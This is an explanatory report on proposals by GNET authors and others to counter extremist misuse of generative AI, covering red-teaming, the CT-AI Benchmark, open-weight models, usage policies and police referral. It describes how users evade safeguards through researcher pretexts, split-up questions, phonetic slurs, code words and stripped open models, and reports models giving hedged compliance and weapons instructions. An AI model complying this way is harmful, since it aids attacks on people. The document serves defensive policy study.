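# GNET recommendations for countering extremist exploitation of generative AI

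## Who GNET's authors are and what they have asked for

The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) is an academic research network at King's College London. It studies how terrorists and violent extremists use technology, and how companies and governments respond. Since 2023 its authors have written regularly about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. They are concerned that extremists will use it to make propaganda, win recruits and plan attacks. They have proposed steps that the companies that build AI models (developers), the services where people post and share material (platforms), and governments could take to counter this.

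GNET belongs to the Centre for Statecraft and National Security, part of the college's Department of War Studies. Older publications name its host as the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation (ICSR), which merged with another centre in May 2025 to form the present one.

GNET's funding comes from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that four technology companies founded in 2017 to keep terrorists off their services. GNET's *What We Do* describes GIFCT as "independent but industry-funded". According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the forum had 39 member companies at the end of 2025 and spent $391,669 on GNET that year, about 12% of its total expenses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, joined in 2025, and X, a founding member as Twitter, left. The other three founders, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, sit on the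 Operating Board, which provides GIFCT's operating budget. Discord and Twitch hold elected seats on the board for 2026.

GNET also does work for these companies that the public does not see. In 2025 it flagged 48 accounts or pieces of content to GIFCT members, and its authors briefed companies on particular threats and gave feedback as the companies developed policies. A GNET author's idea can therefore reach a company with little public record of it.

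Tech Against Terrorism is a separate non-profit, also based in London, which has worked with police, governments and platforms since 2015. Since 2020 it has run a system that verifies terrorist content and alerts the companies hosting it. Public Safety Canada, a government department, supported the launch. The organisations overlap. GNET's *Partners* lists Tech Against Terrorism under "specialist support" and calls it a key partner of GIFCT. But Tech Against Terrorism does its own research and makes its own demands. In July 2026 it published the CT-AI Benchmark, a self-funded test of how AI models respond to requests that would help a terrorist.

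### The proposals

Most of the proposals appeared in Insights, the short articles that GNET publishes on its site. In 2025 it published 120 of them, by 101 authors from 25 countries. A standard disclaimer states that the opinions are "the authors' own" and do not necessarily reflect those of GNET or its partners. GNET has no single programme on AI, so an Insight that calls for regulation shows its author's position, which neither King's College nor the companies behind GIFCT have endorsed.

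It is easier to count GNET's articles on AI than to identify a position they share. In their policy brief *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), GIFCT staff members Saltman and Gilmour counted more than 20 Insights on AI and extremism in two years. Their reading list names 23, but it includes articles on drones in Africa and on the Israeli army's use of AI, so fewer contain recommendations for AI developers.

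Allchorn (2023), a political scientist who had read what the British far right was posting about AI, made one of the earlier sets of requests. *Far-Right Extremist Exploitation of AI and Alt-Tech* asked for safety by design, meaning protections developers build in before release, and for red-teaming, in which people act as attackers to find a system's weaknesses. Koblentz-Stenzler (2024), in *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, drew on several months of monitoring Gab, 4chan and similar sites, where users shared methods for getting round ChatGPT's safeguards and instructions for building models without any.

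Later authors came from other backgrounds. Brenda Mwale, a lawyer specialising in counter-terrorism, wrote in June 2025 about the African Union's AI strategy. The magazine ADF (2026) reports her finding that counter-terrorism is not among the strategy's stated priorities. Also in June 2025, the network's staff published a summary of its annual conference, GNET (2025), which included policy suggestions from the day. The summary is the closest thing to a collective statement, and it only suggests that readers "consider" outside audits. Wells (2025), who wrote *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, is a former head of research at the United Nations' counter-terrorism directorate. Heath (2026), who came from the AI industry, made the most detailed requests in *Closing the Gap*.

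| Author | Date | Addressee | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allchorn | October 2023 | Governments | Use regulation and incentives to bring about safety by design |
| Allchorn | October 2023 | Developers | Red-team for extremist misuse during design; test thoroughly before releasing open-source versions |
| Koblentz-Stenzler | January 2024 | Developers, researchers, governments | Work together against ways of bypassing safeguards and against malicious AI tools |
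| Saltman and Gilmour (GIFCT brief) | April 2025 | Developers, platforms | Share safety strategies and agree on common categories of misuse |
| Saltman and Gilmour (GIFCT brief) | April 2025 | Governments | Write guidance with experts, including on how AI providers should judge causality when they report violence |
| GNET (conference summary) | June 2025 | Developers, platforms | Put new generative features through outside red-teaming; publish summaries of findings and fixes |
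| Mwale, as reported by ADF | June 2025 | Governments | Pay attention to terrorist use when assessing AI's security risks |
| Wells | September 2025 | Governments | Track use continuously without overreacting to single cases; keep exploring regulation of the AI sector |
| Wells | September 2025 | Platforms, governments | Prepare with AI companies for more, and more varied, AI-generated content |
| Heath | August 2026 | Developers, governments, international bodies | Hold regular red-teaming exercises on terrorism and share the results |
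| Heath | August 2026 | GIFCT, developers, government AI institutes | Set up a dedicated channel for intelligence on terrorist misuse of AI |
| Heath | August 2026 | Governments | Create permanently funded units for terrorism risk inside AI safety bodies |

Over three years the requests became more specific. Koblentz-Stenzler called for collaboration but did not say who should convene it. Heath names candidate hosts, such as GIFCT for the intelligence channel, and existing bodies that could serve as models. This makes it easier to check whether anyone has acted on his requests, though it may also make them easier to refuse. An October 2025 Insight on GNET's site offers a reason for the generally slow progress. It uses the term "policy knot", borrowed from earlier scholars, to describe separate institutions with conflicting incentives, whose rules tend to arrive after the harm.

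### What the proposals are meant to prevent

Saltman and Gilmour sort the misuse by purpose. Extremists alter known footage to evade platforms' detection systems, for example by laying cartoon characters over the victims in the livestream of the 2019 Christchurch attack. They also produce propaganda, including racist pop songs that circulated around the time of the August 2024 riots in Britain. Researchers also fear that extremists could use chatbots to recruit people through personal conversations, and AI tools to research bombs or 3D-printed guns. Saltman and Gilmour observe that common misuse, such as better propaganda, tends to carry a lower risk of physical harm, while help with weapons is rarer and more dangerous. Part of the dispute over scale arises because some people focus on the common misuse and others on the rarer, more dangerous kind.

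The sceptical case starts with Allchorn, who examined the Telegram channels of three non-violent British far-right groups and of the activist Tommy Robinson, and found that AI was a small part of what they discussed. Only one post was favourable to AI, encouraging members to generate images. Most of the rest derided it as biased or as a tool of global control. Because the sample covers public channels of non-violent groups, it offers little evidence about attack planning, and Allchorn warned that violent groups might behave differently.

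Two years later, Wells made the argument more broadly, writing that terrorist adoption had been "ad hoc and experimental". Islamic State's Khorasan branch had used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in March and May 2024, but the format did not become established. About 2% of posts on X by British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025 featured AI-generated content. Organised criminals, by contrast, had quickly taken up the technology for fraud and sexual abuse material. Since many of the tools are free and easy to use, Wells doubted that lack of skill or money explained the difference. He suggested that many terrorists may find their existing methods good enough. He found no public case in which AI gave the attacker a capability they would have struggled to get elsewhere.

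An academic chapter by Baele in *Generative Artificial Intelligence* likewise calls extremist use "sporadic and disjointed". Baele also gives a reason not to exaggerate the threat. States tend to answer each new threat with new powers, challengers adapt, and the cycle repeats, which may leave society with a more intrusive security state and a worse security environment.

Newer testimony describes organised, repeated use of AI, which Wells had not found, though it covers only one organisation. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) reports interviews that the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich held in 2025 and 2026 with former members of the Nigerian jihadist group. They described AI as a general-purpose tool in routine operations and explained how militants worked around safeguards. Heath goes further and calls terrorist use of AI for recruitment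 and planning a current, operational threat.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that its incident tracker lists more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant". The cases involve at least 11 tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths.

Such a count can show that the misuse has happened repeatedly and with more than one company's product. It is probably an undercount, since it covers only cases that became public. It cannot show how many of the people killed would be alive if the attackers had not had access to AI, because it includes all the deaths in each incident, and an attacker who asked a chatbot a question may not have needed the answer. The tracker also covers "mass violence" alongside terrorism and violent extremism, so some of its cases may have had no terrorist motive.

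The 16-year-old who carried out the 2025 school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, used AI to draft his manifesto and prepare for the attack, according to Wells. Wells thought it unclear whether all the recent cases of this kind counted as terrorism. A knife attack also does not depend on technical advice. Wells predicted that AI would turn up more often in investigations because people were using chatbots in place of search engines. An increase in such cases could therefore reflect either that change in habits or a growing danger.

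Measuring AI's contribution requires a comparison. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, defines "uplift" as the difference between what a person could assemble from public sources and what the model provides. In 2025, Saltman and Gilmour asked for similar research comparing extremist activity that uses AI with similar activity that does not. Uplift does not capture every harm, though. A 2026 GNET Insight argues that an ordinary chatbot can feed a user's grievance or fixation with no extremist group involved. Baele cites Jaswant Singh Chail, whose long conversations with a chatbot companion played a part in his resolve to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021. If the chatbot contributed to the harm, it did so by encouraging him rather than by giving him instructions.

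The description of terrorist use as merely experimental has therefore become less accurate since September 2025, but the cases counted are still consistent with Wells's narrower point that AI has yet to give attackers much they could not get otherwise. Wells, though sceptical, still wants governments to explore regulation and platforms to prepare. Testing a model before release is worth doing whichever view is right, but Heath's permanent government units are harder to justify if the added danger turns out to be small.

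### Interests and the measure of uptake

Several of the people making these arguments have a stake in them. GIFCT's members include companies that GNET's authors want to see change their practices, and those companies ultimately pay for the network. GNET still publishes calls for regulation, including those by Allchorn and Wells. Its partner institutions receive no technology-industry money through the project beyond the cost of hosting events, though they may hold separate research contracts with companies. Heath works as a red-teamer for OpenAI and Anthropic and runs a start-up that turns red-teaming results into governance advice, so his business would benefit from more red-teaming. He also criticises both companies by name for not treating terrorism as a separate category in their risk frameworks. Tech Against Terrorism offers to help developers build its own classification of terrorist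 misuse into their testing. The proposals may still be sound, but these interests are a reason to look for evidence from people without a stake.

Four grades describe how far a proposal had got by December 2026:

- **Not taken up:** no addressee has publicly committed to the task or begun it.
- **Promised:** an addressee has made a commitment, but there is no public evidence of the work.
- **In use:** at least one addressee is doing it.
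- **Required by law:** a binding rule obliges the addressee to do it, whether or not everyone complies.

The same proposal can earn different grades from different addressees, since one developer may do what another has only promised.

A grade records what an addressee does, but not why. In October 2023, Allchorn asked developers to red-team for extremist misuse, and a company that does so today matches his proposal. But Baele recounts that as early as 2020 OpenAI had commissioned a study of how easily a language model could generate extremist text, and a GIFCT working group on red-teaming published a paper on generative AI about three weeks before Allchorn's Insight. Crediting him with the practice would require stronger evidence, such as a company citing his article or a record of a policy that changed after a GNET briefing.

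## Designing and testing AI models against terrorist misuse

A developer that practises safety by design lists the misuses it wants to prevent, builds protections against them and asks experts to try to break those protections. It fixes the weaknesses they find, releases the model and later tests it again, because users keep discovering new ways to abuse it. Of these steps, GNET's publications mostly cover the testing. Two GIFCT papers from 2025 cover the earlier steps.

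### Listing the misuses

GIFCT's *Artificial Intelligence Working Group Report* (2025) names nine threats and scores each for likelihood and impact. It rates planning a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack as less likely than ordinary attack planning but more damaging. The scores are based on expert opinion, group discussion and evidence from completed and foiled attacks. They are useful for setting priorities but are not measured rates.

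Tech Against Terrorism has a much longer list, with 151 types of misuse. Saltman and Gilmour want companies to agree on a common list, so that small developers can adopt methods that work without paying for all the research themselves. The GIFCT working group says that extremists seek out the least prepared services. This gives large companies a reason to care, since refusing a question achieves little if a start-up's chatbot will answer it.

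Countries define violent extremism differently, which makes a common list harder to write. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, also object to treating violent extremism as one generic category. Jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and nihilists differ in their language, symbols and uses of AI, and safeguards that look for obvious names and slogans miss much of what these groups produce. Czerwinsky and Macdonald want tests that reflect these differences. Such tests would probably catch more, but their higher cost would be hardest for small developers to afford.

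Sharing the tests as well as the list would ease that problem. GIFCT plans an online hub where member companies would build test scenarios together and compare results across models. In December 2025, the hub was still a near-term goal.

### Layers of protection

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and they can train it further on extremist material so that it recognises such content. They can then add filters for requests and answers. In prompt filtering, as Saltman and Gilmour describe it, software examines each request before the model receives it and can rewrite a violent one to make it harmless. Other software removes answers that break the provider's rules.

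A user can get past such filters by spreading a plan over several questions that look innocent. Contextual guardrails counter this by judging each request in light of earlier ones. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* quotes one such refusal, from a test whose results the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN published in March 2026. The chatbot would not tell a user where to buy knives because he had already asked about revenge on bullies, school stabbings and the map of a particular school. For *Safety Divide*, the ADL, an American group that fights antisemitism, asked models for two things that any directory lists and that are alarming only in combination: the addresses of all the synagogues in a city and the nearest gun shops.

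Each layer of protection has drawbacks. A provider that tracks whole conversations has to process more of what its users write, and the GIFCT working group accepts that putting privacy first can limit monitoring. Ordinary users prefer a model that refuses less often, but determined attackers can exploit it more easily. Training against extremist content requires sensitive datasets. Filters work less well in some languages and regions, and they can block legitimate speech. The group found little evidence on whether companies were using these measures too little or too much, and it conceded that the measures "can rarely prevent determined misuse". A developer can therefore expect its protections to stop casual misuse and slow down the rest, which is still useful if many attackers are impulsive or unskilled.

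### Who should do the red-teaming

Allchorn proposes that developers red-team their models during design. This is the easiest proposal to carry out because the developer already has the model and can fix a fault at once. But the developer also decides what to test and what to tell the public. The GIFCT working group reports that the quality of red-teaming "varies drastically" and that protections before launch can be expensive.

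Siegel and Lopes, also writing for GNET, wanted to bring in people with knowledge that developers lack. Siegel proposed joint exercises for AI companies, platforms and intelligence officials. Platforms know how extremists behave online, and officials may know of plots that never became public. However, officials cannot freely share secret intelligence, and a company may not want rivals to see where its model fails. Lopes asked for teams that specialise in coded language, the slang and symbols extremists use to hide their meaning. A developer could hire such a team without any agreement between companies or governments, but the team would need people for each language and movement, and their knowledge would soon go out of date.

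Heath combines several of these ideas in a proposal for regular exercises on terrorism alone, with experts from inside and outside the AI companies. He suggests GIFCT's red-teaming group, Tech Against Terrorism or Britain's AI Security Institute as possible facilitators. Only some of the results would be made public. Publishing everything would teach attackers which methods work, but publishing nothing would leave outsiders unable to check whether the developer had fixed anything.

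Heath also has good reason to insist on regular exercises. He points to two earlier academic tests, a 2024 West Point study with 2,250 requests across five platforms and a 2025 benchmark called XGuard with 3,840 prompts. Both found that safeguards failed at meaningful rates, but neither team has repeated its test, and developers have since replaced their models. In response to the findings published in March 2026, Meta and Microsoft claimed to have made fixes, while Google and OpenAI replied that they already had newer models in place, according to Gizmodo. Only a second test could show whether these changes worked.

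The proposal's weak point is funding. GIFCT spent only about $3.3 million in 2025, and it would be helping to test its own funders' models. A government institute would be more independent of the companies, but it would have to prioritize terrorism over other work. GIFCT's planned hub comes closest to what Heath describes, though the plan is for member companies and doesn't include a public report on each model. No organization had publicly taken up Heath's version when he proposed it in August 2026.

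### The CT-AI Benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism ran its own test, the CT-AI Benchmark of July 2026, which put questions from real terrorist use cases to 27 models. Four were closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. The other 23 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Outsiders had removed the ability to refuse from two of the open-weight models, a process called abliteration.

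Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation, explains the method in his commentary for CTC at West Point. The testers asked each question once, with no follow-up and no attempt to trick the model. Some versions declared an intention to cause harm, some gave no harmful purpose, and some were presented as coming from a researcher. To measure uplift, the testers had software search the web for the same information and graded how much the model's answer added. This comparison addresses the common objection that everything a chatbot reveals is already online.

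| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Full refusals | 57% of responses |
| Refusal followed by the content anyway ("hedged compliance") | 15% |
| Usable help beyond an ordinary web search | About a third |
| Compliance when the user declared a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |
| Compliance by the two stripped models | 89% and 100% |

On its own, the 57% full-refusal rate is weak evidence about safety. If there were exactly 2,500 responses, 1,425 would be full refusals. Of the remaining 1,075, about 830, or more than three-quarters, would give usable help. 375 responses would open with a refusal and then supply the content, and a tester who mistakenly counted those as refusals would report a rate of 72%.

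The rate also depends on which questions the tester picks. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. The same models would refuse about 75% of requests if nine in ten concerned explosives, but about 38% if only one in ten did. The rate does not measure how harmful the answers are. A model that refuses 95 requests in 100 and gives five accurate sets of bomb instructions is more dangerous than one that refuses 60 and answers the other 40 with common knowledge.

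The two stripped models make the overall results look only slightly worse. Assuming every model gave the same number of responses, the other 25 fully refused about 61% of the time and gave usable help in at least 28% of their responses. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public sources. Nine gave accurate operational instructions, and at least seven of those were ordinary models, since only two of the 27 were stripped.

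The ranking of individual models is less reliable. Tech Against Terrorism ranked Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, as the safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest, along with the stripped models. In its press release, Tech Against Terrorism counted almost 2,500 prompts, but Hadley writes of nearly 2,500 responses. If Hadley's wording is right, each model gave only about 92 responses, little more than one for each combination of misuse and stated purpose. A model can answer the same question differently on another day, so a small gap between two models may be due to chance. The test also included only four closed models, too few for a firm comparison with open ones.

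The organisation calls its results a conservative minimum. This is reasonable for the types of misuse it tested, because real users ask again when a model refuses. But the test was in English and covered 26 of the 151 types, so the results are not necessarily a minimum for misuse as a whole. Models may handle the other 125 types better or worse.

CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five of more than 130 models failed a larger test in October. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or if, in hundreds of requests, it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Every stripped model failed, so the overall share depends partly on how many of them the testers included. The result does not mean that three in five answers were dangerous, and it is not comparable with July's figure of a third.

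The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) includes replies from two companies. Meta said its models undergo safety evaluations and its policies forbid harmful use. Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, said it moderates content that breaks its rules but that some of the recommendations could undermine open research. Neither company disputed the scores in its reported reply.

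Tech Against Terrorism has a stake in the results, so confirmation from another source is valuable. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office provided some. It audits federal agencies for the US Congress and has no testing service to sell to developers. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that four leading chatbots supplied information for hypothetical attacks despite safety refusals.

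None of this measures the danger of a chatbot that encourages a user over weeks. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark that the organisation is developing with the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against terrorist use of the internet. The benchmark simulates whole conversations, including ones in which the user glorifies terrorist attacks.

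### Whether terrorism needs its own category

Developers publish two kinds of document that show how they address terrorism. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests it went through. A risk framework lists the severe dangers the company watches for and how it will respond to them. Heath compared both for three companies in August 2026.

| Developer | Extremism in the system card | Terrorism as a distinct area in the risk framework |
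|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: a category in tests of forbidden content | No, though it names terrorists as possible users of weapons of mass destruction |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 and Fable 5: a red-teaming scenario | No |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.5 Flash: no similar language | No |

Heath's comparison suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic test for extremist misuse, though neither company's card defines extremism. Google may run such tests without describing them in its card. Google comes out worst in the comparison, and Heath works as a red-teamer for the other two companies, but anyone can check his reading against the published cards. None of the three had adopted the separate category. The comparison covers only one generation of models, and later cards may differ.

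The argument for a separate category is that the existing ones miss much of what terrorists do. Frameworks concentrate on catastrophes such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, whereas most terrorists use knives, guns, vehicles and simple bombs. They also recruit, raise money and hide from the police. Hadley reports for CTC at West Point that models in the July test complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. He concludes that developers built safeguards around the questions they expected.

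One argument against a separate terrorism category is that a weapons category already covers a bomb recipe, whoever asks for it. Terrorism depends on motive, which a model cannot verify. The jump from 17% to 42% when a user claimed to be a researcher shows that models do badly when they rely on what people say about themselves. Developers might do better to judge the content of an answer and ignore the user's stated purpose. A broad terrorism category could also lead models to refuse historians, journalists and people who work against extremism. If Wells is right that AI has given attackers little they could not get elsewhere, terrorism with ordinary weapons does not belong beside engineered pandemics in a framework for catastrophes.

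These objections are stronger against adding terrorism to the risk frameworks than against testing for it separately. The uneven refusal rates are good evidence that general testing misses things terrorists ask for. A developer can run dedicated terrorism tests and publish the results in its system card without declaring terrorism a catastrophic risk. Czerwinsky and Macdonald ask for roughly this, which would also be cheaper than Heath's full programme and easier for outsiders to check.

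### Open-weight models

Most of these measures depend on the developer keeping control of its model. The developer of a closed model can update its safeguards, watch for abuse and cut off users. After publishing a model's weights, the file that contains everything the model has learned, a developer cannot do any of this for the copies people run themselves, and it cannot recall them.

In the October test, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 after someone had removed its safeguards, according to The Express Tribune. Thorough testing before open release, which Allchorn requests, would not have caught this because the original model passes easily. In late September 2026, more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face advertised uncensored or unprotected models.

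A stripped model can have a low score and still be a poor assistant. Llama 3.1 8B is small, and stripping can make a model perform worse. Hadley writes for CTC at West Point that confident nonsense does not help an attacker. The larger worry is a stripped model that is almost as capable as the best ones. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), which makes it too large to run on a home computer, but a company in a permissive country could strip it and sell access. Hadley knew of no public evidence on whether the newest models of this size can resist stripping.

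There is little evidence of actual use. The October report found one extremist chatbot but no other sign that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it tested. Sceptics argue that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley replies that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer is all of these, and also hard to detect. This is a sound reason to expect more use in future. Because such use is hard to detect, the lack of known cases is less reassuring than it would be for a closed chatbot, whose provider can see what users ask.

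Hadley wants open-model developers to try to strip the safeguards from their own models before release, publish the results, and limit or cancel the release if a highly capable model proves easy to strip. He also wants the companies that host these models and run them for customers to do their own checks. He does not want to ban open models, which let governments, companies and researchers run AI privately and under their own control. The GIFCT working group lists technical ways to prevent modification, but notes that hardware safeguards are mostly untested at scale and that some people may think such measures slow innovation. Hugging Face's objection is strongest against limits on sharing modified models, since researchers modify models for many harmless reasons, and much weaker against asking a developer to test its own model and report the result. As of summer 2026, Hadley knew of no major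 open-weight release whose developer had published such a test.

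## Setting and enforcing rules on use

Even a well-tested model needs rules for its users. The provider, meaning the company that runs the model for customers, writes a usage policy, looks for people who break it, and warns or bans them. In a few cases it must also decide whether to tell the police.

### What the policies forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ban terrorist use, but none defines terrorism or violent extremism in its policy. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. The tracking site ConductAtlas dates the current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* to 12 November 2026. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is almost two years older.

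| Provider | What the terrorism clause forbids | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence" | Case by case, for approved partners |
| Anthropic | Inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism or terrorism; material support for associated organisations or individuals | Contracts with some government customers |
| Google | Content that facilitates violent extremism or terrorism | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or substantial public benefit |

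A song in praise of an attacker promotes terrorism but may not facilitate it. Anthropic's clause covers the song either way. Google would probably have to rely on its separate bans on hatred and incitement, and OpenAI's users have to guess whether propaganda counts as "terrorism". An earlier version of Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* was broader and banned "promoting or generating" such content. According to Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the new text changed neither the rules nor their enforcement, so the wording does not reliably show what the company punishes.

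Similar rules also produce different results. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* put the same request to four chatbots in mid-2026. Google's Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation, and ChatGPT fell in between.

Vague terms let a provider act against movements that were unknown when it wrote the policy, but they also leave users unsure what is allowed. Anthropic's ban on supporting individuals "associated with" extremism could, read literally, cover a lawyer preparing a suspect's defence. Google's clause has exceptions that historians and film-makers can cite, while the other two clauses have none.

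OpenAI also forbids "unsolicited safety testing". Read literally, this would bar an outside group from running a terrorism benchmark on OpenAI's models without permission, although GNET wants more outside testing.

### Catching people who break the rules

Anthropic checks conversations in real time using classifiers, which are versions of Claude that look for particular kinds of violation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar first stage, after which trained staff read the flagged conversation in context and decide whether to dismiss it, ban the user or investigate further. Google says on the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it will notify users of confirmed breaches and that repeated breaches may lead to restrictions.

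In *Melodies of Malice*, Lopes (2024) followed threads on 4chan's politics board whose users made racist and antisemitic songs with the music generators Suno and Udio. Most AI services forbid hateful content in their terms, and Lopes found that automated checks were a significant barrier, blocking attempts and banning repeat offenders. But users learned to spell slurs phonetically, so that the lyrics passed the checks as text but sounded abusive when sung. They also used code words, such as "octopus" for Jewish people. Experienced users coached beginners, and many people tried several services before one worked.

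The ban therefore stopped people who gave up easily, but not those willing to read a forum thread on how to get around it. Lopes gives no success rate, and people showing off their songs on a forum would rarely post their failures. His study is good evidence that workarounds spread quickly, but it cannot show how much propaganda the rules prevented.

Stricter enforcement would catch more of these users, but also more innocent ones. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists 35,000 appeals against bans of all kinds in the first half of 2025, of which about 1,000 (3%) succeeded. The low success rate may mean that most of the bans were correct or that appeals are hard to win.

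### When to tell the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to the police account in Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the victims were her mother and stepbrother, an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13. Whether or not the attack counts as terrorism, a provider faces the same decision about any user who seems to be planning a killing.

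OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account more than seven months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, said an automated system had flagged the account in June 2025. Staff then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. They banned her but made no referral, because they did not see "credible and imminent planning". She also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

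The parties dispute how OpenAI reached that decision. Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some employees had urged the company's leaders to notify the police. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that lawsuits allege the global affairs team blocked the recommendation, which OpenAI denies. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company had filed dozens of motions against the suits by victims and families. British Columbia also sued on 21 September, seeking damages and a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

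After the shooting, O'Leary promised the Canadian government a direct contact for its police, better detection of banned users who return, local sources of help for users in distress, and further work on the referral criteria. OpenAI had already loosened those criteria, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company considers a referral. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria.

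According to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, the company did not answer when asked for the date of that change. O’Leary wrote that the work with outside experts had begun "several months ago", which suggests the new criteria may have predated the shooting. If they did, reviewing accounts banned under the old criteria might have led OpenAI to refer this case to the police before February.

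In the GNET Insight *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, Varga (2026) blames the lack of any established channel from AI companies to the police. But O'Leary's account shows that OpenAI already had a referral procedure in June 2025 and applied it. The weakness was in the threshold or in how people applied it. Varga's proposed remedy of defined thresholds, written criteria and decisions that outsiders can audit suits that problem better than the one he identifies. He developed a product that monitors conversations with chatbots, so he has an interest in more monitoring. Still, an auditable record would help establish who overruled whom at OpenAI.

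Lowering the threshold is harder to defend because plotters are rare. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 500 of them are planning an attack. A detector that catches all 500 and wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000 would flag about 50,000 innocent people, or 100 for every plotter. Staff can dismiss most of these cases, but each remaining mistake may send police to an innocent person's home. Futurism reported fears that armed officers would make mental health crises worse, and that pranksters would type threats while impersonating their victims to provoke a raid.

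Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian law scholar, told paNOW that the police should investigate a company's real safety concerns even when the threat is not imminent. She also called a duty to report every suspicion unworkable. According to 620 CKRM, she expected a legal minimum would probably differ little from the policy OpenAI says it had, in which case a law might not have changed the outcome at Tumbler Ridge. A law could still bind companies with weaker policies. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objects to relying on reports at all, because monitoring private conversations for the police threatens privacy and constitutional rights. It favours regulating how companies design their chatbots instead.

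Anthropic's usage policy commits the company to reporting child abuse to the authorities, but nothing else. However, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*, the company has since July 2026 allowed itself to share consumers' conversations with police on a "good faith belief", without a court order. The change doesn't apply to business accounts or to the interface other companies use to build Claude into their products. Google's enforcement page doesn't mention the police.

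### Identity checks

Lopes proposes that AI services verify their users' identities. He relies on a report from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, and claims only that ending anonymity "may help disrupt" extremist activity. This is plausible because a person who has shown a passport has more to fear from requesting a song about killing people, police can trace whoever made it, and a banned user cannot register again with just another email address. At Tumbler Ridge, an identity check might have exposed the second account, but it would not have changed the decision in June 2025, which depended on the threshold for a referral.

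Requiring verified accounts would harm users who aren't extremists. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and about governments they fear. Verification would link those questions to their legal names, in records that a thief could steal or a court could demand. It would also shut out ordinary users who have no identity documents, though a determined extremist could still use someone else's.

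Identity checks and account bans also do nothing about downloaded models, because there is no account to check or ban. TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a surveillance system that kept working after Anthropic banned the account behind it, because it also ran on local models. The 4chan users Lopes describes would have a strong reason to switch to local models too.

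None of the three usage policies requires all users to prove their identity, but Anthropic runs verification programmes for people in cybersecurity and the life sciences who want looser safeguards for legitimate work. That seems better than Lopes's approach, since only those who want the extra access give up their anonymity. A provider could also ask for identification when a new account appears to belong to a banned user, which would address the repeat offenders without checking everyone.

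### Companion chatbots

Some services let users create a character and share it for others to talk to. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, warned that terrorists could build such characters to recruit people. On Character.AI, he had talked to a character presented as an Islamic State commander, which tried to recruit him. Allen (2025) examined Hall's warning in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* and tried a character modelled on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola, which recommended an Australian neo-Nazi group as a place to start.

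Neither man had evidence that an extremist had made these characters. One character, based on the Christchurch attacker, produced nonsense about being a thermal camera. Allen concluded that terrorist chatbots were possible but not yet a widespread threat. A recruiter's chatbot also depends on people finding it, at least until such programs can seek people out. When Allen wrote in December 2025, the case of Jaswant Singh Chail was still the only confirmed one in which a chatbot had helped to radicalise someone towards political violence.

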